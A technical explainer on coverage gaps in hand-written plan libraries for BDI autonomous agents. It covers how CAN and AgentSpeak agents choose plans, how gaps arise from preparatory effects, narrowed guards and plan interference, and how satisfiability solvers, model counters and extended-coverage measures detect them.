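# Coverage gaps in hand-written plan libraries for autonomous agents, and how exhaustive exploration of executions finds them

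## How an agent picks a plan from a written library

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions as it runs, such as the decision-making software of a satellite, drone or patrol robot. Many agents choose from a plan library, a collection of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Each plan has a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may use the plan. A coverage gap is a situation the agent can encounter in which no plan works, either because no guard holds or because the agent cannot complete any of the plans whose guards hold.

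The problem is defined most exactly for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are named after three parts of the program. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings. This information may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In the code, all three are ordinary data. Beliefs are stored facts, such as `at_home`. A desire is an event, meaning a goal, subgoal or change to which the agent must respond. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, along with the point it has reached in executing that plan.

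### Why programmers write the plans beforehand

Speed was an early reason for using ready-made plans. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues observed in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002) that the agent platforms of the time treated a goal as a trigger for ready-made procedures because their designers meant them for fast-changing surroundings, where lengthy deliberation takes too long. In *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning* (2011), Sardina and Padgham likewise consider user-provided libraries well suited to control tasks with soft real-time demands, meaning deadlines the system should normally meet. Looking up the plans for an event and testing their guards is quick, whereas composing a new sequence of actions may be slow.

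A library also stores expertise. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, call its contents the standard operational knowledge of a domain, meaning recipes for reaching a goal under given conditions. In many of the systems that interest Dennis and colleagues, the agent replaces a human pilot or operator, and people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as the human, given the same information. Written plans make this question practical to answer because an engineer can trace each choice to the event that arrived and the guard that held. Dennis and colleagues value such explanations for certification and for reports after an accident or near miss. However, the agent can handle only the situations its library covers.

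The approach goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its descendant dMARS. dMARS inspired AgentSpeak, a small language that Anand Rao published in 1996. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge judged AgentSpeak elegant but too abstract for building real systems. Jason is a working platform for an extended AgentSpeak, while JACK has had more industrial use. Gwendolen is another AgentSpeak variant and comes with a model checker. Winikoff and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN) in a 2002 paper. CAN includes AgentSpeak and adds failure recovery, concurrent tasks and goals that describe a target state.

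### The form of a plan

A plan in CAN has the form "event : guard ← body". The event triggers the plan, the guard is a logical formula over beliefs (many papers call it the context condition), and the body lists actions or further events, which serve as subgoals and need plans of their own. A semicolon puts two parts of a body in sequence, and a parallel bar lets the agent interleave them.

Each action has a precondition, a set D of facts to delete and a set A of facts to add. The action changes the belief base from B to (B \ D) ∪ A, which means it removes the facts in D and then adds those in A.

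*CAN-verify* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a tool that checks CAN programs, illustrates the notation with an agent that has to get to a conference. The program is short enough to show in full.

| Part | Program text | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | `at_home` | The belief base starts with this one fact |
| External event | `travel` | The agent must respond to a request to travel |
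| Plan | `travel: own_car & driving_distance <- start_car; driving` | With a car and a venue within reach, start the car, then drive |
| Action | `start_car: car_functional <- <{engine_off}, {engine_on}>` | Needs a working car; swaps "engine off" for "engine on" |
| Action | `driving: engine_on <- <{not_at_venue}, {at_venue}>` | Needs a running engine; the agent then believes it is at the venue |

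The names are only labels, so no rule of logic connects `engine_on` with `engine_off`. Only the two sets in `start_car` prevent an agent from holding both. Nothing deletes `at_home`, so an agent that drove to the conference would then hold both `at_home` and `at_venue`.

Guards and preconditions look alike, but the agent tests a guard when it chooses a plan and a precondition when it is about to perform the action. Since `car_functional` appears only in the precondition of `start_car`, this agent can commit to driving without believing that the car works.

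### From event to intention

Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (2010), break the agent's reasoning cycle into named steps. The agent selects an event and retrieves all the relevant plans, those written for that event. It then checks which of them are applicable, meaning their guards hold in the current belief base. It selects one applicable plan and adds it to its intentions. Finally, it selects an intention, possibly a different one, and executes the next part of it.

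Several of these steps involve a free choice. Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025) list three in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*: which event to handle, which plan to use for it, and which intention to advance next. The last choice arises because an agent has to respond to new events while still handling old ones, so it alternates between several intentions. Implementations often make these choices by a fixed rule. Gwendolen, as Xu and colleagues point out, always takes the first applicable plan, although BDI language definitions usually allow any.

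The exact rules of CAN are few, and Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, set them out in full. When the agent turns to an event, it replaces the event with the set of relevant plans, guards attached. From that set it may pick any plan whose guard follows from the belief base. It keeps the others. If P is the body of the chosen plan and R the set of plans left over, the intention becomes

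P ▷ R

which means "carry out P, and fall back on R if P fails". R contains every other relevant plan, including those whose guards were false at the moment of choice.

The agent executes the chosen plan P for as long as P can take a step, and discards the remaining plans R once P is complete. If P is unfinished but cannot take a step, the agent chooses again from R using the same rule, which is called failure recovery. It tests the guards against the current belief base, which may have changed, so a plan whose guard was false at the start may now handle the event, and one that was applicable may no longer be. The agent does not retry the failed plan for the same event, because that plan is no longer in R.

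Any changes P made to the belief base or the world before it stopped remain. Bordini and Hübner stress this difference from ordinary logic programming, where a program can backtrack as if the abandoned attempt had never happened. An agent may have to take further action to reverse those changes before an alternative makes sense, and Jason lets programmers write clean-up plans for that purpose.

Three more rules apply to the agent as a whole rather than to a single intention. The agent can adopt a pending event as a new intention, advance any one of its intentions by a step, or remove an intention that can take no step. The removal rule applies to both finished and stuck intentions, so the agent ends with an empty list of intentions whether it reached the conference or gave up at the front door. Archibald and colleagues note that the original definition of CAN provides no way to determine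 whether the agent handled the event successfully.

### When no guard holds

Under these rules, the travel program ends almost at once. The agent adopts `travel` and retrieves the only relevant plan. The guard requires `own_car` and `driving_distance`, but the belief base contains only `at_home`, so the agent cannot select the plan. A car parked outside would make no difference, because the guard checks only what the agent believes. With no other plan available, the intention can take no step, and the agent removes it. The five-line program therefore has a complete coverage gap. This is hardly a design error, since Xu and colleagues offer the program as a fragment to show the syntax.

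The 2002 version of CAN has an explicit rule that turns a set of plans in which no guard holds into the constant "fail". The 2022 version has no such rule, but the effect is the same because no step is possible. According to Bordini and Hübner, earlier definitions of AgentSpeak discarded the whole intention when no plan was applicable, whereas Jason generates an event marking the goal's failure, and programmers can write plans for that event too. If they wrote none, the agent drops the intention. When no plan is applicable to an event that is not a goal, such as a change in beliefs, Jason puts the event back among the pending events.

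CAN's declarative goals can produce another outcome, an endless loop. Such a goal consists of a success condition, an event to pursue, and a failure condition, and the agent retries the event for as long as neither condition holds. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by way of a chair. When somebody moves the chair, the plan fails, but the cat still has the goal of getting the food, so it finds a route over a shelf. Retrying helps when another plan exists. If no plan for the event is applicable and the failure condition never becomes true, the rules make the agent retry forever unless something else changes its beliefs. The agent never drops the intention, so there is no dropped intention to reveal the gap.

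An agent can also fail to handle an event for reasons that need different fixes. If the library has no relevant plan, the fault is in the program text, and the static checks in CAN-verify report it before anything runs. If relevant plans exist but none is applicable, the fault depends on the agent's beliefs when the event arrives, so an engineer has to know which belief bases can occur to find it. An agent may also select an applicable plan and get stuck partway. In CAN, a false precondition is enough to stop it; Bordini and Hübner give the example of a robot that tries to move while something blocks its way. A subgoal with no applicable plan also stops the plan it belongs to, so an engineer who looks only at the top level sees the failed plan but not the guard further down that caused the failure.

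### The goal-plan tree

Researchers draw this nesting as a goal-plan tree. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, credit John Thangarajah and co-workers with using it to represent the plans and subgoals for each of an agent's goals. Each goal branches into alternative plans, any one of which is enough to achieve it, and each plan branches into steps that must all succeed for the plan to succeed.

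Archibald and colleagues work through a fuller version of the conference agent, which can also fly. With guards in square brackets, its tree looks like this:

```
travel
├─ by car  [own_car, driving_distance]
│    start_car ; driving
└─ by air  [budget_allowed, flight_available]
     book_flight ; get_onboard ; go_to_venue
                   └─ [flight_booked]
                      go_to_airport ; flying
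```

The agent starts with all four beliefs that the two upper guards mention, so both plans are applicable. Suppose it picks the car plan. The action `start_car` needs `car_functional`, which the belief base lacks, so the plan fails at its first step. The failure passes up the tree to the nearest goal with an alternative left, `travel`. The agent tests the flight plan's guard, finds that it holds, and switches to that plan. Booking has no precondition and adds `flight_booked`, which is the guard of the only plan for the next subgoal, `get_onboard`. The agent goes to the airport, flies, and travels on to the venue.

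If the starting beliefs don't include `budget_allowed`, the car plan is still applicable, so checking the guards at the start finds no problem. But `start_car` fails as before, and the flight plan's guard is now false, so the trip fails. This is the other kind of coverage gap, in which the agent has an applicable plan but can't complete any plan.

### Executions as paths through a graph

A CAN agent's state consists of its pending events, its belief base and its intentions. The rules determine which states can follow. A transition system is a graph with a point for every reachable state and an arrow for every possible step. When the rules allow more than one step, more than one arrow leaves the state. At the first choice in the fuller travel program, for example, one arrow leads to the car and another to the flight. An execution is a path along the arrows, and a single test run follows only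 one path. Archibald and colleagues exclude recursive plans, which call themselves directly or through a subgoal, because such plans could make the graph infinite.

Model checking automatically checks a property against every path of a transition system. Engineers state the property in a temporal logic, a notation for describing what happens along a path. For the travel program, Xu and colleagues use the formula A [ F ("at_venue") ], where A means "on every path" and F means "at some point". Replacing A with E would require only that some path reaches the venue. An execution that violates the property is called a counterexample, and a model checker can often return it step by step. In one counterexample for the short travel program, the agent adopts the trip and then drops it.

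The transition system can come from the agent's code instead of a mathematical model of the agent. Dennis and colleagues distinguish ordinary model checking from the model checking of programs, in which a tool such as Java PathFinder runs the actual code through all its possible executions. That removes the risk that the model and the code differ, though it is typically much slower. Another drawback, according to Archibald and colleagues, is that it establishes how one implementation behaves, which may not be how the language's definition requires an agent to behave. For example, if an interpreter always takes the first applicable plan, checking its code will never reach a failure that occurs only when the agent picks the second.

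## How situations come to be left uncovered

In *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions* (2016), Yao, Logan and Thangarajah sort failures by where the agent gets stuck. In a coverage failure, a goal has no applicable plan. In a precondition failure, an action's precondition is false. In a postcondition failure, the agent performs an action but does not get the intended result, perhaps because its gripper is faulty. They assume that programs are written correctly, so they do not consider programmer error. An engineer who wants to close a gap also needs to know how it got into the library. The point of failure is a poor guide to that, because the same missing fact causes a coverage failure if the programmer tested for it in a guard and a precondition failure if only an action needs it.

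### Conditions left to an earlier step

Programmers often write a plan so that one of its steps makes the guard of a later plan true. Waters, Padgham and Sardina (2014), in *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection*, call such a change a preparatory effect, or p-effect, and describe reliance on p-effects as a typical cause of incomplete coverage. Part of their example reduces to two plans:

```
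G1 : A  <- make_B; G2      (plan P1)
G2 : B  <- ...             (plan P3)
```

P1 makes B true and then raises the subgoal G2, whose only plan needs B. Nobody wrote a plan for G2 for when B is false, because P1 should have just made B true. The agent has no usable plan for G2 if B becomes false before it turns to G2, or if `make_B` did not have its intended result.

The conference agent depends on a p-effect too, since it can board only after booking. If the airline cancels the booking before the agent boards, the agent has no plan for boarding. It may still have the money for another flight, but failure recovery will not run the flight plan a second time for the same event.

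Waters and colleagues define the setup distance as the number of subgoals the agent raises between a p-effect and the plan that depends on it. In the fragment above it is one. If P3 did not need B itself but raised a further subgoal whose only plan did, it would be two. A longer distance gives the world more time to undo the preparation, and the rules of their simulation show how much more. Each time the agent raises a subgoal, the simulation redraws each environment variable with probability d, and a redrawn variable comes out true with probability q. If B is true to begin with, the probability that it is true after k subgoals is therefore

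q + (1 − q)(1 − d)^k

With d = 0.2 and q = 0.5, this is 0.90 after one subgoal, 0.76 after three and 0.55 after ten. An agent that finishes one task before starting the next raises only that task's subgoals in the meantime, so k equals the setup distance. In the tests, this agent's average success rate fell from 82.5% to 77.5% as the distance grew from one to three. An agent that rotates among ten tasks raises roughly ten subgoals for each step of setup distance, so B is close to its long-run odds even at distance one. Its success rate was lower throughout but rose slightly with distance, from 72.8% to 74.6%. Waters and colleagues attribute the rise to failure recovery, because the agent has more alternatives to try when the dependent plan is deeper in the tree.

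They base the word "typical" on their own experience with agent programs. They deliberately built the gaps in their test trees from p-effects, so the tests do not measure how often real libraries have gaps of this kind.

### Guards narrowed to force a choice

A guard should state when a plan can work. Programmers also use guards to steer the agent towards the plan they prefer, and Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, report that this is quite common, though they give no count. In their example an agent has to book transport between two cities. Platforms such as JACK rank plans by their order in the code, so a programmer who generally prefers flying puts the flight plan first. But the train is a good option for trips under 500 km, and a fixed order cannot express that. The programmer therefore adds a distance test to the flight plan:

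```
book_transport : flies(Airline, From, To) & distance(From, To) > 500  <- fly
book_transport : station(From) & station(To)                          <- train
```

This works until the train is full. On a 300 km trip, the agent tries the train, finds no seat and looks for another plan, but the distance test rules out flying even if there are flights. Padgham and Singh's full example also has a bus plan whose guard, `true`, always holds, so their agent would take the bus. Without that plan, it would have nothing left to try. If someone later added `distance(From, To) < 500` to the train plan for symmetry, neither the train plan nor the flight plan would apply to a trip of exactly 500 km.

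Padgham and Singh would keep the guard broad and record the preference separately, as a number attached to the plan. Flying scores 5 by default and the train 3, but the train's score rises to 8 for trips under 500 km. On those trips the agent tries the train first, and the flight if that fails. A designer can also create a coverage gap on purpose by following their suggestion that, where a failed attempt is expensive, it may make sense for the agent to choose no plan if every applicable one scores low.

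### Guards that omit what the body needs

A guard can also be too broad, so that it holds when the plan cannot succeed. Meneguzzi and Luck (2009), in *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)*, had to avoid both errors because their agent writes some of its own plans. AgentSpeak(PL) extends AgentSpeak with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of steps leading to a goal. To reuse the resulting plan later, the agent has to give it a guard. Their example is an agent that can travel to work by car or motorcycle, each of which needs fuel. Suppose it also has to leave the house first. Three possible guards for the car plan are:

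```
go_to_work : at_home                                       <- leave_house; drive_car
go_to_work : at_home & car_has_fuel                        <- leave_house; drive_car
go_to_work : at_home & car_has_fuel & motorcycle_has_fuel  <- leave_house; drive_car
```

Only the middle guard fits the plan. The top guard contains only what the first action needs, so the agent may leave the house and then find the car's tank empty. The bottom guard includes a fact that happened to be true when the planner ran, so a motorcycle with an empty tank would stop the agent from taking the car.

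When a body contains only actions, a programmer can find the right guard by working backwards. Let Cᵢ be the facts that action i needs, Aᵢ the facts it adds, and Nᵢ the facts that must hold before action i for the rest of the plan to succeed. For the last action, N is simply its precondition. For each earlier one,

Nᵢ = Cᵢ ∪ (Nᵢ₊₁ \ Aᵢ)

provided the action does not delete anything that a later action needs. The guard must guarantee N₁. For the conference agent's car plan, N₁ is just `car_functional`, the fact missing from its guard, because `start_car` supplies what `driving` needs. Subgoals make the calculation harder, because what they need depends on which plan the agent later chooses for them.

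Some theoretical work excludes such plans from the start. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) assumes that, without outside interference, the agent can complete any applicable plan without failure and recovery. That rules out `e : true <- ?false`, a plan that is always applicable and consists of a test that always fails. It would also rule out the conference agent's car plan, so results that depend on the assumption do not apply to that program.

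Adding `car_functional` to the guard would stop the agent from starting a plan it cannot finish, and an engineer could then see the gap by reading the guards.

### Plans that disable one another

Separately written plans can each be correct and still fail together. Yao and Logan, in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, describe conflicts in which a step of one plan makes a step of another, concurrently running plan impossible. Consider a planetary rover with two tasks:

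```
sample_rock  : battery_ok  <- drive_to_rock; drill
send_picture : battery_ok  <- drive_to_hill; transmit
```

Drilling requires the rover to be at the rock, and transmitting requires it to be on the hill. Either plan works alone, but if the rover interleaves them, it may drive to the rock, drive to the hill and then try to drill. The four actions can occur in six orders that keep each plan's steps in sequence. Only two of the six complete both tasks, because in those the rover finishes one task before starting the other. In the other four, one task gets stuck, and the library has no alternative plan for it.

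Both guards are correct by the backwards calculation, because each drive supplies the location that the next action needs. The fault appears only when someone considers both plans together, and a programmer who adds `send_picture` a year later may never read `sample_rock`. Researchers have long studied such conflicts, for example in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003).

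Interleaving can also restore the missing condition, if a third task happens to take the rover back to the rock before it gives up on drilling. Yao and colleagues call this a positive interaction. Whether an agent has a workable plan can therefore depend on what else it is doing.

### Reactions written apart from the goal they affect

An agent also has to respond to changes while it pursues a goal. In most BDI languages the programmer writes that response as a separate plan, triggered by the change. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, object that the connection between the two plans then exists only in the designer's mind. A delivery robot shows how this can leave a gap:

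```
carry_tray  : tray_ready    <- pick_up_tray; cross_hall; put_down_tray
low_battery : not carrying  <- go_to_dock; recharge
```

If the battery runs low halfway across the hall, the battery plan's guard is false, because whoever wrote the plan did not want it to interrupt deliveries. Under the AgentSpeak rules in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), the agent discards an event that has no applicable plan, so the robot keeps carrying the tray. Nothing in `carry_tray` refers to the battery, since whoever wrote the delivery plan could reasonably assume that the battery plan dealt with it.

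Bordini and colleagues' example is the contract net protocol, in which one agent announces a task, collects bids and awards a contract. In ordinary Jason code, separate plans react to each bid or refusal, and their guards hold only once every participant has answered. With eleven participants, as in their tests, each of the first ten answers has a relevant plan but no applicable one. This is harmless because the agent has nothing to do until the last answer arrives. The lack of an applicable plan for an event can thus be intentional, and a reader cannot tell from the guards alone whether it is.

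Bordini and colleagues propose putting reactions inside the plan for the goal they serve, so that the agent considers them only while it pursues that goal. The robot's programmer could then write a battery response within `carry_tray` that puts the tray down first. But their design allows no reactions outside a goal, so an idle robot would ignore a low battery unless it also had a standing goal of keeping itself charged. Bordini and colleagues interpret the battery reaction as such a goal anyway. The design would close one gap but could open another if a programmer forgot the standing goal. Their evidence concerns how programs are organised and how fast they run, and they did not count coverage gaps.

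### Missing plans and unreachable goals

Some gaps arise simply because nobody thought of the situation. Meneguzzi and Luck point out that a conventional BDI agent relies on its designer to foresee every relevant situation before deployment. The conference agent, for example, can only drive or fly, so with no car and no flight it has no applicable plan. If it could buy a train ticket, the programmer can fill the gap by adding a train plan, but if a storm has stopped all transport, no plan would help. Waters and colleagues mention this second possibility, that a goal may be impossible to achieve from a particular state of the world, as a separate cause of incomplete coverage.

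The library is missing a plan only if some sequence of the agent's available actions leads from the current state to the goal. If no sequence does, any plan the programmer added would also fail. A plan such as `travel : true <- wait` would make the guards look complete without bringing the agent any closer to the venue. The programmer may still want the agent to tell the organisers that it isn't coming, but that is a different goal, which the agent can achieve.

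A planner can help tell the cases apart. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* notes that planning agents can construct a new plan for a goal when no ready-made recipe has worked. In AgentSpeak(PL), the agent treats the goal as unachievable if the planner finds no plan. That conclusion is only as reliable as the planner's description of the available actions. The planner also needs a specification of which state counts as success, which a bare event such as `travel` does not provide.

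An unreachable goal can still be the result of an earlier mistake. Yao and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks its gripper while trying to pick up a block and so cannot try again. No plan that needs the gripper can work after that. But if the robot could have pushed the block instead, the fault lies in the library, which had the robot use the gripper first. An engineer who looked only at the final state would miss this fault.

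### Whether a library can cover everything

One guard can cover a vast number of situations. With n beliefs that are each true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible belief bases, which is over a billion for 30 beliefs, but two plans with the guards `A` and `not A` cover them all. So does a single plan with the guard `true`, like the bus plan or the plan with which AgentSpeak(PL) calls its planner. Waters and colleagues argue that in most realistic scenarios it is not feasible, or even possible, to provide a strategy for every situation. The number of belief bases seems to support this, but their own test trees used pairs of guards like `A` and `not A`, and had full coverage before they removed plans to create gaps.

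A programmer can always provide an applicable plan in one line. Providing one that works is much harder, because some goals can't be achieved from some states, and conditions can change after the agent has chosen a plan. A guard also tests only the beliefs that the programmer thought to include. An agent with no belief about volcanic ash will treat its flight plan as applicable during an eruption, and work on the guards won't reveal the problem until someone adds that belief.

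In a small, closed domain the claim fails. Suppose the commuting agent starts at home and can also walk to work:

```
go_to_work : car_has_fuel                                <- drive_car
go_to_work : not car_has_fuel & motorcycle_has_fuel      <- ride_motorcycle
go_to_work : not car_has_fuel & not motorcycle_has_fuel  <- walk
```

Two beliefs give four combinations, and exactly one plan applies to each. All the plans succeed if the agent is right about the fuel, neither vehicle breaks down and the route is always walkable. Yao and colleagues built comparable guarantees into their test programs. Each of their goal-plan trees can achieve its goal if the agent runs it alone and every action has only its intended outcome, even though the lower plans depend on p-effects.

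Real programs can come close to covering every situation when a protocol limits what can happen. In the bidding stage of the contract net, a participant can bid, refuse or stay silent. The reaction plans handle the first two, and a four-second timer handles silence. This covers the bidding, but the program would need another plan for a participant that wins the contract and never does the work.

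## Checking the guards without running the agent

An engineer can find some coverage gaps by treating the guards as logical formulas. Suppose an event has n relevant plans with guards φ₁ to φₙ, and let D be a formula stating which combinations of beliefs are possible. The guards cover the event exactly when

D ∧ ¬(φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ)

has no solution, meaning that no way of setting the beliefs to true or false makes the whole formula true. The second part is true only when every guard is false, so each solution is a concrete situation in which the agent has no applicable plan.

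The fuller conference agent can drive if it believes `own_car` and `driving_distance`, and fly if it believes `budget_allowed` and `flight_available`. If every combination of these beliefs is possible, the formula becomes

(¬own_car ∨ ¬driving_distance) ∧ (¬budget_allowed ∨ ¬flight_available)

In one solution the agent owns a car, the venue is too far to drive to, and there is a flight but no budget for it. The car and the flight do not matter, because distance and budget alone rule out both plans. Four such pairs of missing beliefs describe all the gaps, which make up nine of the sixteen combinations of beliefs.

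An engineer can list sixteen combinations by hand. For larger guards, the engineer can use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. The solver sets one belief to true or false, works out what follows, and, if it reaches a contradiction, rules out every combination that shares the cause. It therefore seldom has to check combinations one at a time, although the worst case still takes exponential time. If the solver finds a solution, which represents a gap, the engineer can add a condition that excludes it and run the solver again to look for a different one.

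### Which combinations are possible

The result depends heavily on D. Suppose the agent attends only conferences that it could reach by road or by air, so that D is `driving_distance` ∨ `flight_available`. This excludes four of the sixteen combinations, all of them gaps, and leaves five gaps among the remaining twelve. If D is too loose, the solver returns situations that never arise, but a D that is too strict is worse because it hides real gaps. For example, an airline strike could leave the agent with a conference it can't reach by road or by air, and the engineer would never see that case because D excludes it.

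D must also describe what the agent can believe, which may differ from what can be true. In the short travel program, an agent that has driven to the conference believes it is both at home and at the venue. An engineer might reasonably exclude that combination, since no one can be in both places at once. If a later event had no plan for that belief base, the constraint would hide the gap.

### Counting the gaps

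A solver establishes whether a gap exists, but measuring its size requires a model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions. Coverage is the fraction of possible combinations in which at least one guard holds. For the conference agent, this is 7/16, or about 44%, if all combinations are possible, and 7/12, or about 58%, if the rule about flights applies.

Counting solutions is generally harder than deciding whether one exists, since a solver that only has to decide can stop at the first solution it finds. Good counters avoid listing every solution. For example, when a formula splits into parts that share no variables, they count the solutions to each part separately and multiply the results. Such techniques make counting practical for many large formulas, though it can still be slow in the worst case.

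*Measuring plan coverage and overlap for agent reasoning* (Thangarajah, Sardiña and Padgham, 2012) brought this kind of measurement to BDI agents. Waters and colleagues, who later tested the approach, describe it as refining an idea from agent-oriented software engineering. Prometheus, a method for designing agent systems, already recommended that developers look carefully at any goal with incomplete coverage. The 2012 paper added a way to calculate coverage through the whole goal-plan tree, so that an agent could use the figure when choosing which intention to advance.

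A percentage helps an engineer compare events, but it gives every combination equal weight. The short travel program has one plan, which needs `own_car` and `driving_distance`, so its coverage is 25%, but it fails every time because its only initial belief is `at_home`. Likewise, a gap of one in a billion combinations could include the one that holds for most of the time the agent is running. Weighting the combinations by how often they occur would help, but those frequencies are generally unknown. Waters and colleagues could set them in their simulations.

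### Overlap

Guards overlap when more than one plan for the same event is applicable. To test two guards for overlap, the engineer uses the solver to look for a solution to D ∧ φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Adding up the coverage of each plan counts the shared combinations twice, so the engineer must subtract them once. The conference agent's two plans cover four combinations each and share one, so together they cover 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.

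Failure recovery also depends on overlap. If the agent's beliefs have not changed when the first plan fails, another plan can take over only if it was applicable from the start. The conference agent has such a fallback in only one of the sixteen combinations, the one in which it holds all four beliefs. The commuting agent's car, motorcycle and walking plans cover every combination of beliefs but never overlap. If the car breaks down while the agent still believes it has fuel, neither of the other plans' guards holds, and the agent stays where it is.

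An engineer can check for this by leaving out each guard in turn and repeating the coverage test on the rest. If the remaining guards still cover the event each time, the agent will have a second plan to try after any single failure, provided the failed attempt leaves the agent in a state inside D.

### Coverage through the tree

A plan may be applicable to an event but have subgoals with coverage gaps. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore distinguished two measures of coverage, which Waters and colleagues summarise. The basic coverage of a plan is the fraction of belief states in which its guard holds. Its extended coverage is that fraction multiplied by the extended coverage of each of its subgoals, since all of them must succeed. The extended coverage of a goal is the sum of its plans' extended coverage, corrected for overlap.

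Waters and colleagues illustrate the calculation with this tree, in which each letter is equally likely to be true or false:

```
G1
├─ P1  [A]
│    ├─ G2
│    │    └─ P3  [B]
│    └─ G3
│         ├─ P4  [C or D]
│         └─ P5  [D or E]
└─ P2  [not A]
     └─ G4
          ├─ P6  [D and E]
          ├─ P7  [D and not E]
          └─ P8  [not D and E]
```

The calculation starts at the bottom. G2 has one plan, which needs B, so G2's coverage is 0.5. The two plans for G3 cover 0.75 each and overlap in 0.625 of the states, so together they cover 1.5 − 0.625 = 0.875. G3 is uncovered only when C, D and E are all false, which is one case in eight. The three plans for G4 cover 0.25 each without overlapping, so G4's coverage is 0.75.

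P1 has a basic coverage of 0.5 and needs both G2 and G3. P2 also has 0.5 and needs only G4. The top goal therefore has an extended coverage of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.21875 + 0.375 = 0.59375

The paper's text and drawing give different values for the plans' extended coverage. The text includes a plan's own basic coverage, which gives 0.21875 for P1 and 0.375 for P2. The drawing leaves it out and shows 0.4375 and 0.75. Those two numbers add up to more than 1, so the reader has to multiply each by 0.5 before adding them. Either way, G1 comes to 0.59375.

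The basic coverage of G1 is 1, because A is always either true or false. An engineer who tested only the top guards would find no gap, although the guards further down leave about 41% of the belief states uncovered.

### Where multiplication misleads

The product is exact for this tree because no plan shares a letter with the subgoals below it, and G2 shares none with G3. Of the 32 combinations of truth values for the five letters, 19 give the agent a path down the tree on which every guard is true, which is 19/32, or 0.59375. Real guards often test the same belief more than once, so the product may not be exact for them.

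Suppose a plan with guard A has a single subgoal, whose only plan also needs A. If each guard has a 0.5 chance of holding, multiplying the two gives 0.25. The true figure is 0.5, because the agent can choose the second plan whenever it can choose the first, so multiplying makes a sound program look fragile. If the second plan needs ¬A instead, multiplying still gives 0.25, the same score as a plan that works a quarter of the time, even though the agent can never complete the first plan unless A changes along the way.

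Summing over plans has a related weakness. Suppose a goal has two plans that are always applicable, each with one subgoal of coverage 0.5. The goal's coverage is 0.5 if both subgoals need B, 0.75 if one needs B and the other C, and 1 if one needs B and the other ¬B. The individual scores and the overlap of the top guards are the same in all three cases, so no correction based only on those numbers can be right for all of them.

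The remedy is to combine the guards first and count afterwards. Let χ(G) be a formula that is true when the agent can get from goal G to the bottom of the tree with its present beliefs:

χ(G) = the disjunction, over all plans P for G, of φ_P ∧ χ(G₁) ∧ … ∧ χ(Gₖ)

where φ_P is the guard of P and G₁ to Gₖ are its subgoals. For a plan that contains only actions, the guard stands alone. The repeated A now gives A ∧ A, which is true half the time, and the contradictory pair gives A ∧ ¬A, which is never true. The price is a larger formula for the counter to handle.

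Even this count assumes that beliefs stay fixed while the agent works, which is wrong for any plan with a preparatory effect. The simulation rules in Waters and colleagues show how far off each method is. The last three columns give the probability that the agent can use both plans, for three values of the redraw probability d, when a redrawn belief is equally likely to be true or false.

| Upper plan | Lower guard | Product | Combined formula | Still world (d = 0) | d = 0.2 | Redrawn every time (d = 1) |
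|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs A | A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| needs A | ¬A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| needs A, makes B true | B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The product is correct in a world so unstable that nothing the agent knew or did a moment ago matters. In a static world the combined formula is correct, except that neither method accounts for the preparatory effect. Waters and colleagues' tests show this effect. Every task had gaps in two places, yet in a static world an agent that finished one task before starting the next completed all of them, because each preparation was still in place when the later plan needed it. Extended coverage is better at measuring how exposed a task is to change than at predicting its success rate.

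### The same test on requirements tables

Engineers of safety-critical software check written requirements in much the same way. A requirements specification lists the conditions for each of a system's responses, and an engineer can check whether those conditions leave anything out. Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson applied this analysis to the specification of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on such checks, defines completeness as having a response for every possible input and sequence of inputs. In practice, this means determining whether large logical expressions are always true. The expression φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ is always true exactly when its negation has no solution, so this is the guard test with no restriction D.

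Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a similar check for SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a notation that sets out requirements in tables. Their technique automatically detects missing cases, along with type errors, circular definitions and nondeterminism, which arises when two conditions hold together and call for different results. This is the overlap discussed earlier. A programmer may want it in an agent, to give the agent two ways of reaching a conference, but it is a fault in a requirements table. A flight-control table, for example, should not give two values for one output.

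False alarms are the main practical difficulty. A simple checker replaces each comparison between numbers with a letter, which discards the comparison's meaning. For example, x − y > 1200 and x ≤ y + 1200 are exact opposites, but the checker treats their letters as if both could be true or both false. It therefore wrongly reports a conflict and a missing case. When false alarms greatly outnumber real errors, engineers struggle to find the real ones.

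The same thing would happen with the transport agent if both its plans had a distance test. A checker that treated the two tests as unrelated propositions would report an overlap that cannot occur, because no trip is both longer and shorter than 500 km. It would also report the real gap at exactly 500 km. The engineer can remove the false report and keep the real one by adding the missing fact to D or by using a solver that handles arithmetic.

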